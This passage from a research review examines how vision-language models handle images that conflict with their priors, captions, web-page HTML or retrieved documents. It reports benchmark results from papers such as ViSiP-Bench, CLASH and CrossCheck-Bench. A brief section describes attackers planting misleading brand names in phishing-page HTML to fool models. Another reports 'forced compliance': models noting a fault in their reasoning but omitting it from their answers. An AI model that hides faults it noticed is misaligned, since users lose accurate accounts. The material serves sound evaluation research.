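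Examples and hints had larger effects. The researchers showed two models a picture of a four-legged animal and one of a five-legged animal, both correctly labeled. In a stronger version, they also told the models that the labels were verified and hinted that the animal in the question had "an unusual number of legs".

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 correct (%) | GPT-4.1 usual number (%) | o4-mini correct (%) | o4-mini usual number (%) |
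|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 9.5 | 79.7 | 0.2 | 97.3 |
| Two labelled examples | 25.3 | 70.7 | 1.8 | 80.5 |
| Verified labels and a hint | 60.8 | 30.4 | 8.3 | 13.0 |

With the hint, o4-mini almost stopped giving the usual number of legs, but about 79% of its answers were other wrong numbers. The hint largely removed the effect of the prior but didn't enable the model to count the legs.

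GPT-4.1's rise to 61%, which looks more encouraging, could be the result of guessing "five". The prompt had shown the model a five-legged example and indicated that the next animal was unusual, and five was the right answer for three quarters of the pictures. To rule out guessing, the researchers would have needed to give the same hint with ordinary animals and count the false alarms.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. For reasoning models without image tools, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined. This is a correlation, and difficult pictures may lead to longer reasoning.

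The team also tested o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could crop and enlarge images. Its average accuracy was 25%, compared with 23% without tools. The model used the tools for only 30% of the questions, and it got about half of those right. Because it chose when to use them, this result doesn't show how accurate it would be if it had to use them on every question. On the animal pictures, it was right only 8% of the time even when it used tools.

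### Rare scenes and neutral questions

*Seeing is Believing* introduces ViSiP-Bench, a test that uses scenes that are rare but possible, rather than images few users will ever ask about, such as a five-legged puma. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum whose correct answer is 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most of the leading models tested answered 114.

To build the test, the researchers used a language model to list 1,200 common expectations, such as that water flows downwards, and to suggest three real exceptions to each. They searched the web for photographs of these exceptions and generated images when they found too few. Annotators then wrote a question about the unusual detail in each picture, with four answer choices. Every choice had to be relevant to the question, so that a model couldn't find the answer by elimination. The test has 4,500 questions.

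The neutral wording guards against a flaw in some earlier tests. If the question is what is unusual about the colour of a rose, and the choices are red, black, pink and white, a model can rule out red without seeing the picture. The researchers found that models could correctly answer more than 15% of the questions in existing tests without the image. Some of these answers were lucky guesses. In other cases, the model already rated the supposedly odd answer as the most probable one, as Qwen2.5-VL-3B did with pink for the colour of a dolphin.

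ViSiP-Bench therefore measures each model against its own expectations. The researchers first ask every question without the picture, record the model's answer and drop the questions it gets right. They then ask the remaining questions with the picture. The prior adherence rate, or PAR, is the share of these in which the model keeps its earlier answer:

PAR = (remaining questions on which the model keeps its no-picture answer) ÷ (all remaining questions)

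For example, if a model gets 10 of 100 questions right without the pictures and keeps its earlier answer on 36 of the other 90, its PAR is 40%. The table gives the results for six of the 24 models. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Model | Kept its no-picture answer (PAR, %) | Correct (%) | Other wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0 | 69.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 28.6 | 68.0 | 3.4 |
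| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4 | 65.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.0 | 54.9 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.7 | 51.3 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.4 | 34.5 | 10.1 |

GPT-5.5 answered most questions correctly, but about 87% of its errors repeated the answer it had given without the picture. Each question had three wrong choices, so errors unrelated to the prior would match that answer only about a third of the time. Like the bias rate, this result shows that most of the wrong answers came from the prior, but it doesn't show whether the model had encoded the detail that contradicted the prior.

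For open models, the researchers also measured how much the picture changes the odds of the correct answer. Their measure, visual information gain, is the log-odds of the correct answer with the picture minus its log-odds without it. The median for Qwen3-VL-8B was 10.8, which means the picture typically multiplied the odds by about 50,000. The model still got nearly half of the questions wrong, so without the picture it must often have given the correct answer almost no probability, much as in the dog example but with far more extreme odds.

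The overall results in *Seeing is Believing* suggest that larger models resist their priors better than smaller ones, although the paper concludes that they don't. In all six families of open models, the largest model has a lower PAR than the smallest. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, for example, PAR falls from 63% for the 3B model to 37% for the 72B model. The paper's conclusion may still hold for some of the test's six subject areas.

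Prompting had little effect here too. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to focus on the image lowered its PAR by about 2 points, and asking it to reason step by step raised its PAR by 5.

### Whole scenes that break common sense

A number in a boy's handwriting may be too small for a model to make out. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* by keeping only pictures in which the relevant object was one of the main ones. Their test, ContraSense, contains generated scenes such as a gorilla living underwater, a purple lion and a cat larger than a house.

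GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions and questions, and an image generator drew the scenes. Five people checked the results and kept 4,698 of 18,000 candidates. They removed questions that gave away the answer, such as one asking for the colour of "the green tiger".

The main score depends on six multiple-choice questions per picture, which cover the type, colour and number of objects, the relation between them, whether an object defies common sense, and which description captures the main oddity. Each picture gets the score of the model's worst answer, so a single mistake means failure. People scored 96%. The table compares four of the eight models on ordinary pictures and on each type of anomaly.

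| Pictures | GPT-4.1 (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | LLaVA-NeXT-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.1 | 85.4 | 92.0 | 79.2 |
| Unlikely setting | 62.3 | 55.3 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| Wrong colour, material or similar | 58.9 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 38.1 |
| Wrong size | 62.2 | 52.1 | 50.6 | 34.8 |
| Impossible physics | 61.6 | 50.7 | 54.7 | 35.6 |
| Wrong function or state | 45.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 32.7 |

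Every model did worse on every type of anomaly. The last type, which includes burning ice, was the hardest for most of them. But its scores are all multiples of 1/110, so it may cover only about 110 pictures.

Part of the gap in scores between ordinary and odd pictures comes from a change in the questions. The ordinary pictures show different scenes from the odd ones, and the researchers replaced the questions about oddity with questions about what objects are for. When they substituted random noise for the pictures, models still answered more than 95% of the common-sense questions in the ordinary set correctly on average. Questions that can be answered without the picture are easy, and because one wrong answer is enough to fail a picture, replacing a hard question with an easy one can raise the score.

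The way Lin and colleagues read the models' answers adds some noise. If they found no answer letter in a model's reply, they recorded the first option as its answer. They also found that models tended to avoid the last of the five options, regardless of which option was correct.

The models are also old. The newest closed model is GPT-4.1, from 2025, and the others include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. ContraSense shows that these models struggled even with large and obvious anomalies, but it can't show how current models would do.

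### Finding the fault in real photographs

Most questions in the tests so far direct the model to the changed detail. Bhagwatkar and colleagues instead asked models to find the anomaly themselves. They collected 361 photographs and screenshots from Reddit forums on confusing, irritating or unsafe situations, of which 309 contain at least one anomaly and 52 contain none. Five crowd workers described what was wrong with each picture, and experts checked and merged their descriptions.

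The models had to describe any anomalies, and GPT-4o judged whether each description matched one on the list. The researchers combined the results into an F1 score, which penalises both missed anomalies and invented ones. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored highest, at 51.2, while the five open models scored between 24.9 and 36.7. A prompt with several reasoning steps raised GPT-4o's score to 56.6, the best result in the study. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

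When the researchers told the same models what the anomaly was and asked why it was odd, the models gave acceptable explanations in 81% to 91% of cases. GPT-4o acceptably explained 85% of the anomalies it had missed and 91% of those it had found. Lack of knowledge is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the misses. But the question described the anomaly, so a model could often answer without using the picture.

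Even with a correct description, GPT-4o struggled to locate the anomaly. The team compared its bounding boxes with ones people had drawn, dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two boxes covered. Only 22% of GPT-4o's boxes scored at least 0.1, where 1 is a perfect match. Drawing boxes is a separate skill, so a poor box doesn't prove that the model failed to perceive the anomaly.

The researchers also examined 86 anomalies that GPT-4o had reported but that were not on the list. They attributed 44% of these errors to perception, such as a claim that a chair was missing when every place had one. Another 49% were reasoning errors, in which the model misjudged something normal. A different model made this kind of error when it reported the star beside a lift button as an anomaly, although the star marked the ground floor. The remaining 7% involved both perception and reasoning.

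Missing objects and broken patterns were among the hardest anomalies to detect. Models detected them 28% and 29% of the time, compared with 56% for odd text. But when the models had the information that an object was missing, they explained the problem correctly 95% of the time. To detect a missing object, a model has to compare the scene with the objects expected there, because nothing in the picture marks the absence.

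### Asking what is odd and asking about the detail

An expectation can therefore help or hinder a model, depending on the question. A model needs to expect four legs to recognise that a five-legged dog is odd, but the same expectation biases it towards answering "four" when a user asks how many legs the dog has.

This may explain why, in the Reddit photographs, GPT-4o was better at finding the anomalies that people had rated as more surprising, even though these conflict most with what the model expects. When the task is to look for something odd, a sharp conflict may make the anomaly easier to identify. Surprising anomalies may also be easier to see.

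ContraSense allows a direct comparison because it includes both kinds of question. Lin and colleagues selected pictures paired with questions about the odd feature itself. The table gives accuracy on three of the six question types. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Model | Choose the description of the oddity (%) | Colour (%) | Number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6 | 35.0 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 32.0 | 35.4 |
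| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.4 | 33.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.4 | 46.0 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 21.0 | 29.0 | 52.1 |

The closed models were much better at recognising a description of the oddity than at answering a neutral question about colour or number, so they evidently noticed more of the odd scenes than their neutral answers showed. Three of the four open models did worse on the oddity question than on the neutral ones, and two of those three scored roughly at chance on it. The fourth, Llama 3.2 11B, scored 33% on the oddity question and 27% on each of the colour and number questions. Only the four closed models did best on the oddity question, although Lin and colleagues write that nearly all models did.

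The table can't show how much of the difference comes from the prior, because the two kinds of question differ in other ways too. The oddity question offers five descriptions, and a model may find it easier to match a whole description to a scene than to read one exact colour. Small models may also have trouble comparing five long options.

In ordinary use, someone who asks for a caption for the dog photo gives the model no hint of where to look, so a model could answer both kinds of question correctly and still leave the fifth leg out of its caption.

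### When the picture wins

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) finds that models follow the image by default, and that they need a small set of attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention, to answer from prior knowledge. Vo and colleagues' results might suggest almost the opposite, that models ignore pictures whenever they have a firm expectation.

Both findings can be true if the outcome depends on how clear the visual evidence is. GPT-5.5 answered in line with the picture on 70% of the rare scenes in ViSiP-Bench, so a recent model can usually answer correctly even when the picture conflicts with its prior. But one extra leg or stripe is a small change that the model has to count exactly to detect. Extra fingers, which VIA-Bench includes, present the same difficulty.

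Newer models explain only part of the difference, because some older models also got different results on different tests. GPT-4.1 averaged 14% on Vo and colleagues' test but got all six questions right for 60% of the pictures in ContraSense. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the predicted wrong answer to 68% of Vo and colleagues' questions, but on ViSiP-Bench it kept the answer it had given without the picture on only 37% of questions. The questions also differ in form, since ViSiP-Bench always includes the correct answer among four choices, while Vo and colleagues usually asked for a number.

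Model size has opposite effects in the two tests. The bias rate in Vo and colleagues' test rose from 53% for the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL to 68% for the 72B version, while PAR in ViSiP-Bench fell from 55% to 37%. A larger model may have stronger expectations but also interpret scenes better. If so, it would do better on scenes that are easy to make out, but gain little when the answer depends on counting small parts. The smaller model's lower bias rate also partly overstates its advantage, because many of its other answers were wrong too. It answered 17% of Vo and colleagues' questions correctly, compared with 14% for the larger model.

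## Text that contradicts the picture

When a user adds a caption or document that describes a picture wrongly, the false statement is part of the input, whereas a picture of a five-legged dog conflicts only with what the model learned in training. To catch the false statement, the model has to interpret the picture correctly and check the text against it.

### Four steps to catching a contradiction

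Suppose someone uploads a photo of a white cat with the caption "A fluffy black cat sitting on a red couch" and asks what colour the cat is. Catching the contradiction involves four steps:

1. Extract the claim from the text (the cat is black).
2. Find the part of the picture that the claim is about (the cat, not the couch).
3. Compare the two.
4. Treat the difference as worth reporting, instead of just answering "white" or "black".

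A model does not have to work through these steps in order, but failing at any one of them is enough to keep it from mentioning the contradiction.

Models can usually extract the claim easily when the text is short. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave three models brief, accurate descriptions of everyday photos without the photos, and the models answered 84% to 90% of the questions correctly. It is harder for models to extract a claim that a question only implies, as in "Which of the dog's four legs is raised?"

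Models are less reliable at finding the right part of the picture. *CrossCheck-Bench* (Tian, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on pictures from online shopping listings. One task was to read the text on the main product and ignore any other text in the picture. The models scored between 51% and 85%, while human experts scored 93%. Checking a claim about a number is harder still, because the model has to find every item.

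Models also have trouble with the comparison itself. *Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)* tested eight models on 534 documents and other items with deliberately inserted errors. The models were good at finding inconsistencies within a single medium, particularly text, but struggled when the text conflicted with an image. Unlike two sentences, a sentence and a picture are in different forms, so a model has to relate them to each other before it can compare them.

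Even a model that detects the difference may not report it. "White" is a natural answer to a question about the cat's colour, and answering doesn't require a comment on the caption.

### Captions with one wrong detail

*CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) tested whether models would report such contradictions. It used photos from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with captions written by people. A language model changed one object or attribute in each caption and wrote a question about the changed detail. The test has 1,289 questions, 655 about changed objects and 634 about changed attributes, and a person checked each one. The researchers edited the captions rather than the photos because image editing often leaves visible traces that a model might detect.

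In the multiple-choice version, one answer fits the photo, one fits the caption and one fits neither. The correct answer is "Conflicting information – cannot answer." In the open version, the model writes its own short reply.

Popordanoska and colleagues describe this as a test of spontaneous detection, but they instruct the model to report any conflict between the photo and the description. This makes the test easier than an implicit one, which gives no such instruction. The table gives results for nine of the models. In the multiple-choice version, the remaining answers either matched neither the photo nor the description or weren't in a usable form.

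| Model | Reported the conflict, multiple choice (%) | Followed the photo (%) | Followed the caption (%) | Reported the conflict, open answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 91.6 |
| GPT-5 | 86.8 | 1.1 | 10.7 | 81.2 |
| InternVL 1.5 | 16.7 | 25.5 | 52.4 | 18.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.6 | 69.6 | 12.3 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.8 | 71.4 | 18.3 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 7.5 | 75.0 | 15.6 | 20.9 |
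| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.1 | 77.0 | 14.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3.8 | 81.5 | 12.8 | 19.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.1 | 32.3 | 44.7 | 0.0 |

Two leading models of 2025 caught most of the contradictions. But 13 of the 16 models in the multiple-choice test chose the correct option less often than the 25% expected from random guessing, so they must have been avoiding it. The option's wording may be part of the reason, because it says that the model cannot answer the question, even though a model that can make out a white cat can answer it.

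Qwen3-VL-30B's wrong answers suggest that poor perception doesn't explain most of its misses. It chose the answer that fitted the photo 81% of the time, so in most cases it had probably encoded the detail that the caption got wrong. The model may have ignored the caption, failed to compare it with the photo, or found the difference and answered the question anyway. GPT-4.1 Mini reported almost three times as many conflicts when it could write its own answer, which suggests that on at least some questions it had found the difference and answered anyway.

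Answers that follow the caption are harder to interpret, because the model may have missed the detail in the photo or may have encoded it and still repeated the text. When GPT-5 failed to report a conflict, it followed the caption about ten times as often as the photo. But it reported most conflicts, so its failures may be mainly cases where the photo was hard to make out.

It is also reasonable to object that the scoring treats the photo and the caption as equally authoritative, since someone who asks about the cat in a photo would usually expect an answer based on the photo. "White" is a poor answer mainly because the model was instructed to report conflicts. A low score can therefore mean that the model failed to follow that instruction or that it failed to detect the contradiction.

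### Sorting the open answers

The researchers scored the open answers with a program that looks for forms of the words "conflict" and "contradict", and for the answer that fits the photo or the caption. A reply such as "The cat is white, although the caption says black" contains neither word, so the program wouldn't count it as reporting the conflict. The instructions specify a fixed phrase, which should make such replies less common.

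The four categories are meant to be mutually exclusive, but GPT-4.1 Mini's shares add up to more than 105%, so some replies must have been counted twice. As a check, two language models re-sorted the answers of four open models. They found conflicts in about 20.5% of InternVL 1.5's replies, close to the program's 18.7%, and in about 2.5% of replies from the much weaker mPLUG-Owl-1, compared with the program's 6.6%.

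To measure false alarms, the researchers also tested models on the photos with their original captions. InstructBLIP, an older open model, reported 64% of the conflicts in the multiple-choice test but correctly answered only 43% of the questions with accurate captions. InternVL 1.5 reported few conflicts but correctly answered 93% of the accurate-caption questions. The published results for accurate captions cover only open models, so they don't show how often GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro would raise a false alarm.

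### The details that models miss most

The leading models caught changed animals and colours most easily. In the multiple-choice test, GPT-5 caught 97% of the changed animals and 95% of the changed colours, but only 78% of the changed household items and 76% of the changed numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores, except that it caught 86% of the changed numbers. Changed conditions in the surroundings were the hardest to catch, at 58% for GPT-5 and 67% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the reported margins of error imply that this category has only about a dozen questions.

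The contrast is clearest in GPT-4.1 Mini, which reported 66% of the colour conflicts but 3% of the number conflicts in its open answers. Models count badly, so many of the missed number conflicts could come from perception. If a model can't tell whether a photo shows three or four boats, it can't reliably notice that the caption gives the wrong number.

The supplement to *CLASH* adds 271 captions that misstate a spatial relation, for example by placing a dog behind a man when it is in front of him. GPT-5 caught 68% of these in the multiple-choice version, 19 percentage points less than in the main test. Nearly 12 of those points come from a rise in answers that matched none of the options, from 1% to 13%, rather than from GPT-5 following the wrong source.

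Model size didn't reliably help. Qwen2.5-VL scored 8% at 7B and 16% at 32B, but Qwen3-VL-30B did worse than Qwen3-VL-8B. A shortage of suitable training examples may matter more, since LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 0% to 77% in the open version after training on similar contradictions.

### Contradictions in shopping listings

Some contradictions are harder to detect than one wrong word in a caption. A reviewer on a shopping site may have to combine a logo, a title, a price and knowledge of the brand to decide that a listing is misleading. Tian and colleagues built CrossCheck-Bench to test models on this kind of work. They collected 22,800 real listings and inserted contradictions such as swapped prices and mismatched brands. The benchmark has 14,690 questions in 15 tasks, divided into three levels.

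- *Perception* tasks need one basic skill, such as recognising a brand or locating the main product.
- *Integration* tasks combine skills. For example, the model has to say whether a given brand sells the kind of product in the picture.
- *Reasoning* tasks add rules or judgements about the seller's purpose. In one of them, the model has to decide whether a listing uses a brand's name to sell something the brand doesn't make.

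Tian and colleagues report that accuracy falls consistently from the first level to the third, citing GPT-4.1's drop from 85.3% to 75.7%. But those two figures come from one task each, reading the text on a product and judging whether the item in a marked area is for sale. Averaging accuracy across all the tasks at each level gives a different pattern.

| Model | Perception (%) | Integration (%) | Reasoning (%) |
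|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.0 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 69.6 | 79.6 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.3 | 78.7 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.7 | 66.4 | 59.3 |
| Average of all 13 models | 69.0 | 76.7 | 63.1 |
| Human experts | 92.8 | 94.7 | 88.5 |

All 13 models scored higher on integration than on perception or reasoning. On average, reasoning accuracy was about 6 points lower than perception accuracy and almost 14 points lower than integration accuracy, though two models scored slightly higher on reasoning than on perception.

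Not all tasks at the perception level are easy. One is to pick the most reasonable price for a product from four options, which depends on knowing prices as much as on the picture. It was the hardest perception task for people too.

Tasks that share some skills make a better comparison. The models averaged 90% at saying whether a brand sells a type of product, 71% at working out the role a brand plays in a listing, and 59% at doing the same from video frames. Guessing explains part of the first drop, since the first task is a yes-or-no question and the second has four options. Still, the results suggest that models can often gather the relevant facts from a listing without drawing the right conclusion.

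In the Qwen2.5-VL family, size helped least with reasoning. Between the 7B and 72B versions, the average rose by almost 11 points for perception and about 12 for integration, but by less than 4 for reasoning.

The test's averages are a limited measure of how well models catch contradictions, because some of the reasoning tasks don't involve a mismatch between text and picture. In one, the model has to decide whether a seller has hidden a logo to avoid detection. The gap between models and people is also smaller than the reported human average of 95.2% suggests, because the human scores for the 15 tasks average 91.9%.

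### When the text wins

CLASH shows that models differ in which source they follow. Deng and colleagues tested this more directly in ten models, using questions about everyday photos, scanned documents, visual maths problems and web pages. For all but the web pages, they had GPT-4o write one true and one false description per question, each with enough information to answer it without the picture. They also tried irrelevant Wikipedia passages, and they warned the models that the added text might contain errors.

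They asked each question with the picture alone, with the text alone and with both. They then looked at the questions for which the first two answers differed, and calculated a text preference ratio (TPR):

TPR = (answers that match the text-only answer) ÷ (answers that match either the text-only or the picture-only answer)

A TPR of 80% means that when the model followed one of the two sources, it followed the text four times out of five. The table shows how often five of the models followed false text and how accurate they were when given only the picture.

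| Model | Documents: accuracy / TPR (%) | Everyday photos: accuracy / TPR (%) | Visual maths: accuracy / TPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 87 / 3 | 67 / 10 | 56 / 29 |
| GPT-4o | 85 / 18 | 78 / 27 | 59 / 49 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 91 / 37 | 86 / 29 | 55 / 70 |
| Claude Haiku | 69 / 48 | 50 / 83 | 41 / 77 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 54 / 88 | 79 / 86 | 36 / 84 |

False text made some models much less accurate. On everyday photos, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy fell from 79% to 29% and Qwen2-VL-7B's fell from 86% to 51%, while Claude Sonnet's stayed about the same. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy dropped even though its TPR was only 29%. The false text probably led it to give many answers that matched neither the image nor the text, which TPR doesn't count.

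Deng and colleagues' term for this tendency, "blind faith in text", fits some models better than others. Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o followed the text more often on the kinds of question they found harder to answer from the picture. Relying more on a second source when the first is unclear is sensible, even though it led to errors here because the text was false. LLaVA-NeXT-7B fits the term better, because it followed the text 84% to 88% of the time on all three kinds of question, although its accuracy from the picture alone ranged from 36% to 79%.

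The researchers also found that Qwen2-VL-7B followed false text about photos 29% of the time and true text 13% of the time. They take this as a sign that the model is bad at telling true text from false. However, the two figures come from different sets of questions. The answer in a true text differs from the model's picture-only answer mainly where the model misread the picture or worded the same answer differently.

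Deng and colleagues also report that models follow text more when it comes before the image, perhaps because language models give extra weight to certain positions in a sequence. The larger version of LLaVA-NeXT followed text less, with a TPR on photos of 68% for the 34B version and 86% for the 7B version. The researchers suggest that the underlying cause may be that language models learn from far more text than image-text pairs, but this remains a hypothesis supported only by a theoretical analysis.

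### A check for fake websites

The web pages in the study come from a dataset for detecting phishing, in which criminals imitate a known company's website to steal passwords. A detector can compare the brand a page displays with the page's address. A multimodal model can identify the brand from a screenshot and the page's HTML code, but the criminals control the HTML and can fill it with misleading brand names.

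In the test with misleading HTML, Molmo-7B-D identified the right brand on 41% of the pages, compared with 87% from the screenshot alone. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet were unaffected, at about 90%, and Qwen2-VL-7B fell only from 90% to 86%. The test isn't evidence that a working detector has been fooled, but it shows how following the text could create a security problem, because an attacker could mislead a vulnerable model without changing anything a visitor sees.

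### When the picture wins

CLASH and the tests by Deng and colleagues seem to disagree, since many models in CLASH mainly followed the photo. The age of the models is probably one reason. In CLASH's multiple-choice test, Qwen2-VL-7B followed the photo and the caption about equally often, at 45% and 42%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the photo 71% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-8B 77%. Newer LLaVA models also followed the photo more often than older ones. Newer training may have made these models rely more on pictures, but their low detection scores show that it didn't teach them to point out the mismatch.

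The difficulty of the task can also change which source a model follows. Megagon Labs' *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?* summarises the company's experiments on six models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL. In one task, the models had to find the roots of a polynomial, the points where its curve crosses zero, from an equation and a plot that disagreed about one root. With a simple linear equation, the models relied almost entirely on the text. With equations of degree three or four, they tended to follow the plot, where a model can read off the roots without solving the equation.

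In a second task, the models had to say whether two points in a network were connected. They followed the written description when the network had fewer than 10 links, and the picture almost every time when it had 32 or more.

The researchers then asked each model which source would be easier to use, and compared its reply with the source it actually followed. The two tended to match for the stronger models, especially GPT-4o. The models also favoured pictures on tasks where they did badly with text alone, and text where they did badly with pictures alone. This evidence is correlational, and a model's statement about which source is easier may not describe what determines its answers. But it fits the pattern in Claude Sonnet's and GPT-4o's results on false text, and it may explain why short descriptions that state the answer are so influential.

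A model that preferred whichever source was easier to use would often choose the wrong one, because a wrong caption in plain language is easier to use than a crowded photo. In the Megagon tests, some errors that a model made with the picture alone remained even when it also had text that could have corrected them.

A model can't safely trust either the image or the text by default, since the photo can show the wrong product and the description can contain a mistake. Ignoring all text would have protected the models from the false descriptions in these tests, but it would also make them useless for checking documents.

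### When retrieved documents disagree with what a model knows

Many systems retrieve documents and add them to the input before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. These documents are a third source of conflict, because they can contradict both the picture and the facts the model learned in training. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (Jia, Du and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studies such conflicts with 1,593 items of knowledge and 2,701 images.

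The researchers first asked the model each question without a document to see what it would answer from its own knowledge. Then they asked again with a false document that paired another picture of the same subject with an incorrect description. For example, the document might show the Sydney Opera House but call it the White House.

When given one false document and multiple-choice questions, the four main models kept their original answer 49% to 67% of the time and followed the document 27% to 41% of the time. Jia and colleagues conclude that multimodal models tend to favour stored knowledge, unlike text-only language models in earlier studies. These figures are averages, and the results differed greatly between types of fact. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false document.

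| False detail in the document | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | GPT-4o mini (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date in a person's life | 96 | 73 | 64 |
| A person's nationality | 71 | 70 | 63 |
| A person's occupation | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| A date in a brand's history | 91 | 77 | 78 |
| A brand's creator | 20 | 23 | 7 |
| A brand's product | 4 | 15 | 7 |

The models usually accepted a wrong date but almost never a wrong occupation. This may be because a model has learned many facts that fit a famous person's occupation, but few that would rule out a birth year of 1974 when the correct year is 1971. If so, the models again follow the outside source more when their own evidence is weak.

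They also resisted most false names for things they could recognise. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept its original answer to 64% of these questions and followed the document on 22%. Jia and colleagues attribute this to training that emphasises perception over factual reasoning. The picture itself may be a simpler explanation, since a photo of the Sydney Opera House is evidence against the name "White House", but a photo of Elon Musk contains no evidence of his birth year.

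The models didn't always favor their stored knowledge. When the researchers supplied two false documents that contradicted each other and let the models write their own answers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed one of the documents 50% of the time and kept its original answer 38% of the time. Every conflicting document in this test was false, but in practice people use retrieval partly because a model's knowledge is out of date, so keeping the original answer isn't always a good sign.

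Jia and colleagues also asked the models directly whether there was a conflict, and included documents without one. The four models averaged 75% to 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. They differed more in the kinds of errors they made. On documents about what something is, InternVL3-8B wrongly reported a conflict for 5% of the accurate ones and missed 56% of the false ones. GPT-4o mini wrongly reported a conflict for 27% of the accurate ones and missed 12% of the false ones.

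## Noticing a fault and answering anyway

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught most of the false captions in CLASH, but they had been told to report any conflict. People rarely ask for this in an ordinary request. When they don't, a model that doesn't mention a fault may have missed it, or may have noticed it and answered as asked. Researchers have looked for the second case, called forced compliance, mainly by changing the question or reading what models write before they answer.

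### The same fault, with and without a question about it

RUMS, the test set that Yan and colleagues used for their implicit and explicit tests, has 654 pairs of an image and an instruction. Each pair has one of four kinds of hidden fault:

- *Missing object* (142 pairs). The instruction is to pick up the frying pan from the front burner and wash it, but there is no pan on the burner.
- *Ambiguous reference* (82). The instruction is to turn off "the computer" and store it away, but the photo shows two laptops.
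- *Contradictory facts* (272). These include the lipstick page, where the instruction is to find the brand.
- *Unworkable goal* (158). The instruction is to clean a marble statue safely with the tools shown, which are a vinegar spray and a steel-wool pad. Both would damage the marble.

In the implicit test, another model, o1-mini, judged whether each reply dealt with the fault, and its verdicts closely matched those of human experts. The explicit questions were all yes-or-no. The table shows the results for six of the nine models.

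| Model | All faults, implicit (%) | All faults, explicit (%) | Contradictions, implicit (%) | Contradictions, explicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 34.7 | 90.7 | 50.7 | 84.6 |
| o3 | 31.5 | 83.5 | 25.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o | 35.4 | 65.1 | 32.4 | 28.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.8 | 63.8 | 39.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4 | 62.6 | 35.3 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5 | 43.0 | 18.8 | 3.3 |

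All nine models scored higher overall on the explicit test. The gap was widest for o4-mini and o3, at 56 and 52 percentage points. Yan and colleagues conclude that models can often find these faults but don't do so unless prompted.

This is convincing for o3 and o4-mini. A model that said "yes" to every explicit question would score 54%, but these two scored at least 75% on all four kinds. The correct answer is always "yes" for two of the kinds and always "no" for the other two, so a habit of giving one answer can't explain their scores, though it could easily explain those of some smaller models.

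GPT-4o's overall explicit score combines two different results. On the three other kinds of fault combined, its accuracy rose from about 38% in the implicit test to 91% in the explicit one. On contradictions, its accuracy fell slightly when the researchers asked whether the page contained one. If a model says there is no contradiction even when asked, it is more likely to have missed the contradiction in the implicit test than to have noticed it and answered anyway. Qwen2.5-VL-72B shows the same pattern. The contradictions come from web pages, slides and posters, where a model has to find two statements and compare them, whereas it can detect a missing pan just by looking at the burner.

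### Faults in the reasoning but not in the answer

The explicit test can't show whether a model noticed the fault when nobody asked about it. Yan and colleagues therefore repeated the implicit test, but asked each model to write its thoughts in one marked block and its final answer in another. The judge scored the two blocks separately.

GPT-4o's reasoning dealt with the fault in 40.9% of cases, but its final answers did so in only 17.7%. The other four large models had gaps of 15 to 18 percentage points. The four small models had almost no gap because they rarely mentioned the fault in either their reasoning or their answers. An earlier version of Yan and colleagues' paper covered six models and found the gap only in the two commercial ones. The later version added two large open models with similar gaps, so the gap appears to depend more on a model's ability than on whether it is commercial.

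For o3, the gap between reasoning and answers depends almost entirely on the kind of fault. Its reasoning scored 35 points higher than its answers on contradictions, but the two scores were nearly equal on missing objects and unworkable goals. The model recognised 96% of missing objects in the explicit test but dealt with only 28% in the implicit one. If it had noticed the others and left them out of its answers, some should have appeared in its reasoning. It more likely didn't check whether the objects were there unless asked. Forced compliance therefore explains o3's failures on contradictions better than its failures on missing objects.

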